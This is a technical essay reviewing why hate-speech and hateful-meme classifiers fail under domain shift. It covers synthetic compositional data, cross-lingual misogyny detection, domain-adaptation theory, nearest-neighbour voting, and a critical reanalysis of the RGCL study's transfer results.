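A classifier may fail on a post even when it has seen every phrase in it before. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues tested this with PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators marked the part of each post that names the target, the part that makes a threat, and so on. In real posts, certain insults go with certain groups. To break this link, the researchers had language models write U-PLEAD, a dataset of about 364,000 synthetic posts that combine each target with each kind of expression equally often.

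They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to mark threats. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on real posts scored 17 points lower on synthetic posts than on real ones, even though the threats in the synthetic posts came from PLEAD. Most of its errors were missed threats. For example, it detected "should be shot" after a direct insult to lesbians, but not in a sentence about some people's hostility to Indigenous Australians. Some synthetic posts are awkwardly written, which may account for part of the loss. But the model trained on U-PLEAD did almost as well on real posts as the model trained on real posts, so awkward writing in the training data did little harm.

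Balanced data helped the model much less with the full task, deciding whether a post is hateful and in what way, than with finding the parts of a post. Calabrese and colleagues built a second test set, TARGET, from new combinations of phrases, many of which include targets or expressions missing from U-PLEAD. They combined each model's micro-F1 scores (F1 with all classes pooled) on TARGET's eight tests into a geometric mean. The best model, with 75% synthetic training data, had a mean of 50.3, compared with 46.9 for the same model trained only on real posts. Even a perfect model would not score 100, because an expert who checked a sample found that only 76% of the labels were correct, but 50.3 is still far below 76.

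### Taboo words that are harmless in another language

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, found that phrases that are literally insults to women but are used as general exclamations explain much of the failure to detect misogyny across languages. For example, Italians use "porca puttana" roughly like "bloody hell".

Nozza fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on text in 104 languages, on tweets in English, Spanish and Italian. On Italian tweets about women, a model trained on English and Spanish had a macro-F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on Italian. The difference was much smaller on tweets about immigrants (0.71 and 0.78). The model trained on English and Spanish correctly classified 9 of the 294 Italian tweets about women that contained certain exclamations, while the Italian model correctly classified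 291.

The Italian model's success may partly come from a shortcut too. All 276 test tweets containing "porca puttana" are labelled harmless, so if the training tweets are similar, a model can do well by treating any tweet with the phrase as harmless. It might then miss a hateful tweet that includes it. A classifier trained on labels from the target domain learns about that domain, but it also learns the quirks of the sample it was trained on.

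Adding a few labelled tweets in the target language greatly improved performance. Nozza added 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data. Averaged over ten random selections, macro-F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.66. For Spanish, the same step added 29 tweets and raised macro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.70.

Larger language models can also rely on misleading cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), GPT-4o's score on a sentiment task fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when the test broke the usual link between sentence patterns and subject matter. That experiment did not involve hate speech.

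### Three kinds of shift

These causes can be described as differences between domains in one or more of three probabilities. If x is a post and y its label, P(x) is the frequency of each kind of post, P(y|x) is the probability that a given post counts as hateful, and P(y) is the overall share of hateful posts, known as the base rate.

Suppose a source dataset has 100 hateful and 100 benign posts about the people of Northby. The word "lazy" appears in 80 of the hateful posts and 10 of the benign ones. A classifier that flags every post with "lazy" has a precision of 80/90 and a recall of 80/100, so its F1 for the hateful class is 0.84. In the target domain, people now compare Northby residents to snails instead, and "lazy" appears in only 10 of 100 hateful posts and 10 of 100 benign ones. The classifier's precision is now 10/20 and its recall is 10/100, so its F1 falls to 0.17. Its accuracy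 falls from 85% to 50%.

P(x) has changed, because "lazy" is now in 10% of posts instead of 45%. The base rate is still 50%. Whether P(y|x) has changed depends on what x includes. If x is the full post, P(y|x) is the same, because a reader could apply the same rule in both domains. But for a classifier that registers only the word "lazy", the chance that a post with the word is hateful has fallen from 89% to 50%. The football tweets are a real example of this. A new definition of hate, however, changes P(y|x) even for someone who reads and understands every word.

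A change in the base rate can lower F1 just as much. Suppose "lazy" is still in 80% of hateful posts and 10% of benign ones, but only 1% of posts are hateful. Among 10,000 posts, the classifier correctly flags 80 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its precision is 7% and its F1 is 0.14, slightly worse than in the snail example. The two cases differ in AUC, which stays at 85% when only the base rate changes but falls to 50% when the cue stops working. Abuse is far more common in most research datasets than on Twitter, so most classifiers will face a lower base rate when a platform starts using them.

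### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Take a family of classifiers, such as all the logistic-regression heads that could sit on a given encoder. For any classifier h in the family, let ε_S(h) be its error rate in the source domain and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target domain. Then

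ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

(The full theorem has another term, which allows for estimating d from a limited number of posts.)

The first term, the source error, is what ordinary training reduces.

The second term, ½d, measures how much the source and target posts differ in ways that matter to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the source posts and some share of the target posts, and ½d is the largest difference between those shares across all pairs. Researchers can estimate it approximately, without hate labels, by training a classifier to tell source posts from target posts. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the estimate.

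The third term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in the family can achieve. It is large if no classifier in the family works well in both domains.

On target posts, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on target posts than on source posts. On source posts, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds proves the formula.

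Conflicting definitions of hate raise λ. Suppose two datasets contain the same 100 posts, but the annotators gave 20 of them opposite labels. The divergence is zero because the posts are identical. Any classifier will be wrong about each of those 20 posts in one of the datasets, so λ is at least 0.20 however good the encoder is.

Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. That expectation suits spam filtering, one of their examples, better than hate speech, because people mostly agree about what spam is. In a 2020 comparison described by Yin and Zubiaga, Fortuna and colleagues averaged the word embeddings of each class in several datasets. They found that Davidson's "hate speech" was very different from Waseem and Hovy's "racism" and "sexism", but fairly close to the hate classes in two other datasets.

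A weak encoder also inflates λ. If the encoder in the Northby example registers only "lazy", the best single classifier is still the one that flags the word. Its errors are 15% and 50%, so λ is 0.65. Adding the source error of 0.15 and ½d of 0.35 gives a total of 1.15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is useless as a forecast here. It is still useful for separating the causes, because they have different remedies.

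### What new labels can repair

Ben-David and colleagues also considered training on labels from both domains, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. They showed that this weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). As α approaches 1, the difference disappears, and so does the influence of the old definition and the old cues. But a small number of target labels gives a noisy estimate of the error.

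In the Northby example, suppose the encoder also registers comparisons to snails, which appear in 80 of the 100 hateful target posts and 10 of the 100 benign ones. A head refitted on labelled target posts can learn this cue, and F1 returns to 0.84. But if the encoder registers only "lazy", hateful and benign posts have the same mixture of embeddings, and adding labels cannot raise accuracy above 50%. A nearest-neighbour vote fails too, because the neighbours of any new post are as likely to be benign as hateful. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) describes a good representation as crucial for this reason.

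Nozza's result with 25 Italian tweets shows that a few labels can help a lot, but fine-tuning could change the encoder as well as the head. A retrieval system with a frozen encoder can't change its embeddings. Adding labelled target examples to its database should correct for a change in P(y|x), including a new definition of hate, but only if the encoder still gives hateful and benign posts in the new domain different embeddings.

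## How a nearest-neighbour classifier decides, and why it might transfer

In RGCL and RA-HMD, a nearest-neighbour vote takes five steps:

1. The encoder turns every labelled item into an embedding.
2. A search program stores the embeddings and their labels in an index, which serves as the retrieval database.
3. When a new item arrives, the same encoder turns it into an embedding.
4. The search program finds the k stored embeddings most similar to the new one.
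5. The labels of those k items vote on the answer.

Both systems measure the similarity of two embeddings, g and h, by the cosine of the angle between them, g·h / (‖g‖‖h‖). The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Both systems search with Faiss, an open-source library from Meta. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes two options: comparing a new embedding with every stored one, or running an approximate search, which is faster but may miss some neighbours. Approximation is useful for very large collections, but a full comparison with the 8,500 training memes of HatefulMemes takes only about 9 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Users can add embeddings to an index at any time, and Douze and colleagues note that this makes a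 nearest-neighbour classifier easier to update than a neural network. Faiss only finds the closest embeddings, and it depends on the encoder whether these belong to items with the same label.

### The vote

In the RGCL paper, Mei and colleagues weight each vote by similarity:

score = σ(y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + yₖsₖ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity of neighbour i to the new item, yᵢ is +1 if that neighbour is hateful and −1 if it is benign, and σ is the sigmoid function used in logistic regression. If the sum is positive, the score is above 0.5 and the classifier labels the item hateful.

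Suppose a moderation team has a database of memes about a football final, and someone posts a meme that compares the people of Northby to snails. With k = 5, the classifier retrieves three benign memes and two hateful ones, none of them very similar to the new meme. The team then labels three other snail memes as hateful and adds them to the database.

| | Five nearest neighbours | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
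| Before | Benign 0.70, 0.60, 0.58; hateful 0.55, 0.50 | −0.83 | 0.30 |
| After | Hateful 0.92, 0.90, 0.88; benign 0.70, 0.60 | +1.40 | 0.80 |

The answer changes from "benign" to "hateful", although the encoder's weights have not changed. A logistic-regression head would give the snail meme the same score before and after, because its decision boundary is fitted to the source data and does not move until someone refits it.

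The example works partly because k is small. If the team had added only the first two snail memes, the sum would have been 1.82 − 1.88 = −0.06, and the answer would still have been "benign". A larger k requires more new labels to change the answer. RGCL uses k = 10 and RA-HMD uses k = 20. If the new hateful memes have a similarity of 0.9 and all the other neighbours are benign with a similarity of 0.5, the answer changes after four new memes at k = 10 and eight at k = 20.

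A large k has advantages too. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, the first version of the RA-HMD paper, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy and AUC rose with k and levelled off at about 20. Their databases held thousands of labelled target memes, so a new meme could have 20 relevant neighbours. A team with only a handful of labels for a new trend may not have that many.

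Other weightings give distant neighbours less influence. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, compared four voting rules on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. With equal votes, and with two rules that weight votes by similarity, accuracy fell once k became large because distant neighbours had too much influence. Their own rule gives each neighbour a weight of 1/(2 + rank), and its accuracy rose with k and then levelled off. Under this rule, two new snail memes would have been enough. In the main results, however, all four rules were 83% to 84% accurate, compared with 81% for copying the label of the single nearest neighbour.

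### Heads, votes and prototypes

A related method needs less computation than the vote because it stores only one embedding per class. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) average the embeddings of the hateful training posts to get a hateful prototype, and do the same for the benign posts. A new post gets the class of the prototype with the higher cosine similarity to it. They report that 50 examples per class can be enough to build useful prototypes.

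Mathematically, a pair of prototypes is closer to a head than to a vote. If m₁ and m₀ are the hateful and benign prototypes, scaled to length 1, then a post with embedding g is hateful when g·m₁ > g·m₀, or equivalently when

g·(m₁ − m₀) > 0.

This is the decision rule of a logistic-regression head with weights m₁ − m₀ and no constant, except that the weights come from averaging instead of training. Building prototypes from target labels is therefore a quick way to refit a head.

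The vote also becomes a classification head when k covers the whole database and all embeddings have length 1. The sum in the voting rule then equals g·(total of the hateful embeddings − total of the benign embeddings), and the difference in parentheses is a fixed set of weights. As k grows, the decision depends less on a few similar items and more on overall averages.

| | Logistic-regression head | Nearest-neighbour vote | Prototypes |
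|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | One weight for each number in the embedding, and a constant | Every labelled embedding | One average per class |
| Decision boundary | Flat | Can bend around individual items | Flat |
| Effect of adding one labelled item | None until somebody refits the head | Immediate, but only for similar items | A small shift for all items once the average is updated |
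| Effect of having more benign than hateful examples | Lowers scores, unless training corrects for it | Adds benign votes | No systematic effect |

The vote's main advantage over the other two is that its boundary can curve. A new kind of hate may sit in a small region of the embedding space, surrounded by harmless posts. A few labelled examples can change the vote in that region without affecting decisions elsewhere, while there may be no flat boundary that classifies both the region and its surroundings correctly.

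Geirhos and colleagues showed that new categories can be added with almost no effect on existing ones. They added labelled photographs from 64 new categories to a database of ImageNet photographs, leaving the encoder unchanged. The system classified about 87% of new photographs from those categories correctly, and its accuracy on the original 1,000 categories changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the experiment compared only voting rules and didn't include a linear head refitted on the same 64 categories, so it doesn't show whether retrieval used the new labels better than refitting would have.

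### What the theory guarantees

According to *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014), the mathematical study of these classifiers began with Fix and Hodges, who proposed the method in the early 1950s. The best-known result is from Cover and Hart (1967). Let R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the embeddings. As the database grows without limit, the error rate R of copying the single nearest neighbour's label satisfies

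R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

With a huge database, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour gives at most twice the lowest achievable error. For example, suppose annotators label a certain kind of post hateful 10% of the time. The best possible classifier always answers "benign" for these posts and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest neighbour is almost identical to the new post, so its label is also hateful 10% of the time. The two labels disagree if exactly one of them is hateful, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Giving more neighbours equal votes brings the error closer to the minimum, to about 12% for k = 3 and 11% for k = 5.

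The result has three limits. First, R* depends on the encoder. If hateful and benign posts have the same distribution of embeddings, R* is 50% on a balanced test set, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Second, the database has to be large enough for the nearest neighbour to be very close. *ECE 6254* (2020), lecture notes from Georgia Tech, warns that this often fails when embeddings have many dimensions. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that nearly identical items have nearly the same chance of being hateful. This assumption is doubtful for the confounders in HatefulMemes, where a small change to a picture or caption reverses the label.

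Third, the database and the new items have to come from the same distribution, which can be true if the database holds labelled target items. Source items come from a different distribution than items in a new domain, so Cover and Hart's theorem gives no reason to expect a vote among them to work on new content.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, proved a result for databases that mix source and target data. They assume covariate shift: the mix of posts changes, but the chance that any given post counts as hateful does not. Their result depends on the transfer exponent, γ, which measures how thinly the source data cover the regions where target items are found. It is 0 if source items are reasonably common wherever target items are, and infinite if some target items lie outside the range of the source data.

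For a vote over n_S source labels and n_T target labels, with a suitable k, the error above the minimum is at most a constant times

(n_S^a + n_T)^(−b), where a = d₀ / (d₀ + γ/α).

In this formula, α describes how smoothly the chance of being hateful varies between similar items, d₀ grows with the dimension of the target data, and b is a positive number that depends on d₀ and on how many items are borderline. The formula effectively converts source labels into target labels. If γ is 0, then a is 1, and each source label is worth about as much as a target label. If γ/α equals d₀, then a is ½, and 10,000 source labels are worth about 100 target labels. If γ is infinite, then a is 0, and even a huge number of source labels is worth about one target label. (These exchange rates ignore constants.)

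Kpotufe and Martinet also proved that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabelled data from both domains. This favours nearest neighbours, but it doesn't show that they transfer better than trained heads, because another method could match the rate or do better on data that are easier than the worst case. The result also holds only if the definition of hate stays fixed. If the definition changes, as it does from HarMeme to HatefulMemes, the bound gets an extra term for the disagreement between the two definitions, and more source labels can't remove it.

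Their work also suggests which new items a team should label first. They start with the labelled source items and an unlabelled batch from the target domain, and find the 2k nearest neighbours of each target item. If fewer than k of these neighbours already have labels, somebody labels the item; otherwise it can stay unlabelled. When old examples cover the new domain well, the team has to label few or no new items.

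A vote can work with labelled source examples alone if they cover the target domain well enough. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives convergence rates for this case when the task is to predict a number instead of a class.

A vote among source examples can transfer worse than a linear head. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two on five variants of the ImageNet test, using the same frozen encoder and only the original ImageNet labels. The head did better on four of the five, by 2 to 13 points, and the vote did better on sketches, by 2 points. With a far larger database of machine-generated labels, the gaps narrowed, but the head still led on the same four. These results are for image classification, not hate speech, but they make it harder to argue that voting transfers better in general.

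### How a vote goes wrong

The head probably does better partly because it can give no weight to some parts of an embedding, while cosine similarity counts every part. Suppose an encoder represents each post with three numbers. The first two encode the topic (football or the water shortage), and the third is positive for hateful posts and negative for benign ones.

- Hateful football post: (1, 0, 0.2)
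- Benign football post: (1, 0, −0.2)
- Hateful water-shortage post: (0, 1, 0.2)

The hateful football post has a similarity of 0.92 to the benign football post and only 0.04 to the other hateful post, so its nearest neighbour gives it the wrong label. A head that puts all its weight on the third number classifies all three posts correctly, so the embedding contains the information needed, but topic dominates the distances.

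Real encoders have this problem too. In the RGCL paper, Mei and colleagues show three hateful memes, each with two benign confounders. HateCLIPper, the CLIP-based model that RGCL builds on, gives each hateful meme a similarity of 0.70 to 0.91 to its confounders. If the confounders were in the database, they would probably be retrieved and count as votes for "benign". RGCL trains the encoder to make such pairs less similar, but the training uses source examples, so the encoder may not separate hateful from benign memes on a topic it has never seen.

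Wrong labels are another source of error. If they are scattered at random, the other neighbours usually outvote them. But annotators tend to make the same mistake on similar posts, as they did with the friendly African American English tweets in Davidson's dataset. All the neighbours of such a tweet may have the same wrong label, and then a larger k won't help. A head trained on these labels would also learn the mistake, but with a vote, a moderator can look at the neighbours behind a bad decision and correct their labels without retraining.

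Wilson (1972) studied automatically cleaning a database by deleting every item whose label disagrees with the vote of its neighbours. This removes many random errors, but it could be harmful for memes because a correctly labelled confounder, like a mislabelled item, is surrounded by items with the opposite label. The procedure might therefore delete the examples the system most needs.

The base rate of the database also affects the vote. Only 36% of the HatefulMemes training memes are hateful, compared with 50% of the test memes. Suppose the encoder doesn't capture what makes a new meme hateful or benign, so that its 20 nearest neighbours are effectively a random sample. A typical sample has 7 hateful memes and 13 benign ones. If each has a similarity of 0.6 to the new meme, the sum is −3.6 and the score is 0.03. That score would indicate that the meme is almost certainly benign, even though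 the neighbours provide no information about whether it is hateful.

The share of hateful posts ranges from 31% to 68% across the four text datasets that Proskurina and colleagues use. The same uninformative embedding would therefore tend to be classified as benign with one database and hateful with another. Giving the rarer class's votes more weight corrects for this. In the example above, counting each hateful vote 1.8 times brings the score to about 0.44. On a live platform, where hate is much rarer than in most labelled datasets, the team would need to correct in the other direction.

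The score of 0.03 also shows that the voting rule doesn't produce probabilities. The rule adds up the votes instead of averaging them, so the scores become more extreme as k increases. With k = 1, even an exact copy of a hateful meme scores only σ(1) = 0.73. With k = 20 and a similarity of 0.9 for every neighbour, 11 hateful neighbours out of 20 give a score of 0.86, and 12 give 0.97. A team that automatically removed everything above 0.95 would remove posts even when 8 of the 20 most similar examples are harmless.

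This saturation hardly affects AUC, because σ keeps the scores in the same order. (32-bit arithmetic does round the score to exactly 1 when the sum is above about 17, so some of the most clearly hateful items tie.) Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 depends only on whether the sum is positive. But a team that wants to act on the scores needs to convert them into probabilities first, for example by fitting a one-variable logistic regression to the sums. That requires labelled items from the target domain that are not in the database, since any stored item would be its own nearest neighbour.

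## Meme experiments with CLIP encoders: the RGCL study

Mei and colleagues developed RGCL to fix a weakness in HateCLIPper, a small meme classifier built on CLIP. They presented it at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024, together with a transfer test from HarMeme to HatefulMemes. In one part of that test, a nearest-neighbour vote and a logistic-regression head use the same encoder and labels, so they differ only in how they turn an embedding into a decision.

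### HateCLIPper

*Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) lists the results of earlier systems on HatefulMemes. Picture-only models had an AUC of 54% to 58%, and a caption-only BERT model had 69%. Averaging the scores of a picture model and a caption model hardly helped. VisualBERT, which processes both together from the start, reached 75%. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 84.5% on a separate test split by combining several large models and adding information about the race and gender of people in the pictures.

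HateCLIPper did about as well with a much simpler design. CLIP's frozen encoders turn the picture and the caption into separate lists of numbers. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures with text that usually described them, but a meme's caption often means something different from its picture. Kumar and Nandakumar therefore added a trainable layer after each encoder to convert each list into 1,024 numbers adapted to memes. The system then multiplies the two adapted lists element by element and passes the result through a few more trainable layers to a classification head.

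The multiplication helps with memes whose meaning depends on a clash between picture and caption. Suppose one of the 1,024 numbers measures how pleasant something smells (real ones rarely have such a clear meaning). The caption "love the way you smell today" might have a value of 0.8, a photograph of roses 0.9 and a photograph of a skunk −0.9. The product is 0.72 for the harmless rose meme and −0.72 for the mean skunk meme. A caption about how skunks stink might have a value of −0.8, and its product with the skunk photograph would be 0.72, so only the mean meme has a negative product.

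With this design, HateCLIPper had an AUC of 85.8% and about 5 million trainable parameters. Placing the two lists side by side instead gave at most 83.8%. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gave 85.1% but required 1.1 billion trainable parameters.

Kumar and Nandakumar point out that HateCLIPper's AUC is higher than the 82.7% reported for people. People are still more accurate, with trained annotators getting 84.7% right, compared with 76.0% for HateCLIPper when Mei and colleagues ran its code. AUC measures how well memes are ranked from least to most likely to be hateful, which puts people at a disadvantage if they only answer yes or no.

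### Close neighbours with opposite labels

Mei and colleagues argue that HateCLIPper makes mistakes because it gives hateful memes and their benign confounders such similar embeddings. In their three examples, HateCLIPper's head gives the hateful memes scores of 0.454, 0.385 and 0.038, so it misses all three at the usual threshold of 0.5.

But the head gives the six confounders scores of 0.005 or less, so any threshold between 0.005 and 0.038 would have classified all nine memes correctly. The embeddings therefore contained the difference between hateful and benign memes, and the head had learned to detect it. A vote works less well on such embeddings because the features a meme shares with its confounders still affect the result.

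### Training with retrieved neighbours

RGCL changes the training of the layers after CLIP. For each training meme, the method compares the meme's embedding with those of three kinds of example:

- The most similar training meme with the same label. For a hateful meme that compares the people of Northby to snails, this might be another hateful snail meme.
- The most similar training meme with the opposite label, called a hard negative. This might be a nature photograph of a snail with a harmless caption.
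- All memes with the opposite label in the current batch, the group of 64 memes that the training procedure handles at once.

A Faiss search finds the first two among the labelled training memes. The embeddings change during training, so the system recomputes the whole database after each pass through the data.

The contrastive loss for one meme is

−log( e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + Σ e^(sⱼ)) ),

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the retrieved meme with the same label, and the sum runs over the similarities sⱼ to all the memes with the opposite label. The loss is low when s₊ is high and every sⱼ is low.

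For example, suppose there is only one meme with the opposite label. If the similarity is 0.8 to the same-label meme and 0.7 to the opposite-label meme, the loss is 0.64. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and −0.7, the loss falls to 0.18.

Mei and colleagues add this term, with equal weight, to the cross-entropy loss of the logistic-regression head. The paper prints the cross-entropy term without its minus sign, presumably a misprint, because the loss as printed would reward confident mistakes.

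In practice, a hateful meme in a HatefulMemes batch of 64 is compared with about 41 benign memes, plus the hard negative. If all the similarities are equal, the contrastive loss is 3.76. It reaches its minimum, 1.90, only when the same-label meme has a similarity of 1 and all 42 others have a similarity of −1. Training therefore keeps pushing the two classes towards opposite ends of the embedding space, even after a boundary between them would classify every meme correctly.

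The published examples are consistent with this. After RGCL training, the similarities between the three hateful memes and their confounders range from −0.57 to −0.998, and the head gives each hateful meme a score above 0.99. The improvement is smaller on a larger sample of 24 confounder memes that the researchers picked from HatefulMemes' validation set, where the number classified correctly rose from 16 to 20.

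### Results without a change of domain

When the training and test memes both come from HatefulMemes, RGCL with a logistic-regression head has an AUC of 87.0% and an accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 85.5% and 76.0% for HateCLIPper. These are averages over three training runs, and RGCL's results vary by about 0.2 points between runs. On HarMeme, RGCL raises AUC from 89.7% to 91.8% and accuracy from 84.8% to 87.0%.

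The paper also compares RGCL with two fine-tuned large multimodal models. On HatefulMemes, Flamingo-80B (80 billion parameters) has an AUC of 86.6% and LLaVA (13 billion) has 85.3%. RGCL could match them with about 5 million trainable parameters, which was notable in 2024.

The gain over HateCLIPper depends on the retrieved neighbours. Removing the same-label neighbour lowers AUC on HatefulMemes from 87.0% to 86.0%, and removing the hard negative lowers it to 86.1%. Removing both lowers it to 85.5%, the same as HateCLIPper's. Training doesn't converge without the opposite-label memes from the batch. More neighbours don't help, and using four hard negatives per meme instead of one lowers AUC to 85.7%.

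The method of finding neighbours matters less. Mei and colleagues also tried a keyword search over each meme's caption and the names of objects detected in its picture. The best version of this search still achieved an AUC of 87.0% and an accuracy of 78.1%. RGCL also improved AUC by 1.2 to 4.4 points with each of four other pretrained encoders in place of HateCLIPper.

The evidence from other kinds of meme classification is weaker than it looks. Mei and colleagues report average gains of more than three points on Memotion7K, a dataset with labels for humour, sarcasm, offensiveness and motivation, but RGCL may have learned nothing useful from it. For humour, RGCL has an accuracy of 76.3% and an F1 of 86.6%. A program that always answered "humorous" would get the same scores, because 1,433 of the 1,878 test memes have that label. The scores listed for offensiveness also match an "always yes"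 program, but only with the class sizes given for sarcasm. Those listed for motivation match with the class sizes given for offensiveness, so some rows may be out of order.

### From HarMeme to HatefulMemes

For the transfer test, Mei and colleagues trained HateCLIPper on HarMeme, with and without RGCL, and tested both versions on 1,000 memes from HatefulMemes. The table gives AUC and then accuracy, both in percent. The last two rows show the same systems trained on HatefulMemes.

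| Trained on | Classifier | Target labels | With RGCL | Without RGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | Logistic-regression head | None | 59.4 / 50.9 | 52.4 / 49.5 |
| HarMeme | Vote, HarMeme database | None | 60.0 / 57.2 | 55.8 / 51.9 |
| HarMeme | Vote, HatefulMemes database | 8,500 | 66.6 / 59.9 | 54.4 / 50.3 |
| HatefulMemes | Vote, HatefulMemes database | 8,500 | 86.7 / 78.3 | 84.6 / 73.3 |
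| HatefulMemes | Logistic-regression head | 8,500 | 87.0 / 78.8 | 85.5 / 76.0 |

A HateCLIPper classifier trained on HarMeme in the ordinary way, using its own head, has an AUC of 52.4% on HatefulMemes. The full retrieval system has 66.6%, a gain of 14.2 points. RGCL training accounts for 7.0 of those points, raising AUC to 59.4%. Replacing the head with a vote among the same HarMeme memes adds 0.6 points, and replacing those memes with labelled ones from HatefulMemes adds the other 6.6.

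The share of the gain credited to each step depends on the order of the steps. Without RGCL, the vote scores 3.4 points higher than the head, and adding target labels lowers AUC by 1.4 points. RGCL training then adds 12.2 points. In either order, the encoder's training method contributes the most, and the vote contributes much less.

### The vote and the head with equal labels

The first two rows of the table give the fairest test of voting. With RGCL, voting leads by 0.6 AUC points, which is too small a difference to mean much. In a test with 500 hateful and 500 benign memes, an AUC near 60% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of test memes alone. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller, since both classifiers are tested on the same memes, but the paper gives no error estimate for the transfer results.

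The vote has a clearer lead in accuracy, 57.2% to 50.9%. Since the two classifiers rank the memes about equally well, the likely cause is a badly placed threshold in the head. A rough calculation supports this. If the scores of hateful and benign memes follow bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy that any threshold can give on a balanced test set is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the vote's AUC of 60.0%, the formula gives 57.1%, almost exactly its actual accuracy. For the head's 59.4%, it gives 56.7%, about six points more than the head achieved. (The formula also works well for the vote trained on HatefulMemes, predicting 78.4% when the actual figure is 78.3%.)

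A better threshold would therefore probably remove most of the vote's lead. A team that knew half the new memes were hateful could set the threshold at the median score, with no new labels. On a real platform, the team would not know the proportion and would need some labelled memes to estimate it. The vote's threshold happened to suit HatefulMemes without adjustment, but we can't tell from one test whether it would suit other domains.

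Without RGCL, the vote's lead in AUC is larger, 55.8% to 52.4%. This is some evidence that voting helps when the encoder has had only ordinary training. But both scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give, so neither classifier would be much use.

It makes sense that RGCL narrows the difference. If training pushes hateful and benign memes towards opposite ends of the embedding space, embeddings differ mainly in their position between the two ends. The head measures that position directly. A new meme near either end has neighbours mostly from the class at that end, so their vote gives much the same answer as the head.

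### Adding 8,500 target labels

With the HatefulMemes database, the RGCL system has 8,500 labelled examples of the right kind of meme, with the right definition of hate. Its AUC rises from 60.0% to 66.6% and its accuracy from 57.2% to 59.9%. The labels clearly help, but accuracy rises less than AUC, probably because most of the database's examples are benign. The formula suggests that a better threshold could raise accuracy to about 62%.

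The same labels do not help without RGCL. HateCLIPper's AUC falls slightly, from 55.8% to 54.4%, and its accuracy falls to 50.3%. The confounders in the new database are a plausible cause. RGCL training on HarMeme evidently made the encoder somewhat better at separating such memes in HatefulMemes too. This comparison is the strongest result in the paper's favour, because both systems use the same labels and voting rule.

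Even so, the improved system recovers only a quarter of the lost AUC. When it trains on HarMeme and has no target labels, its AUC on HatefulMemes is 26.7 points lower than when it trains on HatefulMemes itself. Storing the target labels narrows that gap by 6.6 points, to 20.1. The remaining gap in accuracy is 18.4 points.

The remaining loss comes from the layers after CLIP, not from CLIP itself. The third and fourth rows of the table use the same frozen CLIP encoder, database and voting rule, and differ only in which memes the researchers used to train those layers. The system scores 86.7% when the layers are trained on HatefulMemes, so CLIP's output must contain most of the information needed. The layers trained on HarMeme discard some of that information, or combine it in a way that makes the wrong memes look similar.

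RGCL's loss function may contribute to this. It pulls together memes with the same HarMeme label, which may erase differences that matter under the HatefulMemes definition.

### The claim of effective transfer

Without retraining, Mei and colleagues' system gets 428 of the 1,000 test memes wrong when it has no target labels and 401 wrong when it has 8,500. Guessing would get about 500 wrong, and the system trained on HatefulMemes gets 217 wrong. These results don't support the paper's claim that the system can "effectively transfer to the unseen domain" without retraining and maintain high AUC and accuracy.

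The claim looks stronger in the paper because the comparison is with large multimodal models that also did badly. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo-80B had an AUC of 46.4% and LLaVA had 57.9%. The best was Lens, which converts a picture into text for a language model, at 59.4%. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than those available in late 2026. RGCL's vote with the HarMeme database beats Lens by 0.6 points, and neither system had target labels. The lead is 7.2 points with the HatefulMemes database, but that comparison is unequal because Lens received none of the 8,500 labels.

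The comparison with a fine-tuned LLaVA has the same problem. After training on HarMeme, LLaVA has an AUC of 56.3% and an accuracy of 54.3% on HatefulMemes, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. This is a fair comparison for the retrieval system with the HarMeme database, which leads by 3.7 points of AUC and 2.9 of accuracy. Mei and colleagues also present it as fair for the HatefulMemes database, but that version should be compared with a LLaVA model fine-tuned on the HatefulMemes labels. In another table of the paper, that model has an AUC of 85.3% and an accuracy of 77.3%, far ahead of the retrieval system's 66.6% and 59.9%.

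Retraining is also quick for a system this small. Fine-tuning LLaVA on HatefulMemes took four hours on four data-centre processors, but a team with 8,500 labelled memes could retrain RGCL in half an hour and gain about 20 points of AUC. Mei and colleagues recommend adding new examples to the database instead, but in their own experiment this helped far less than training on the examples.
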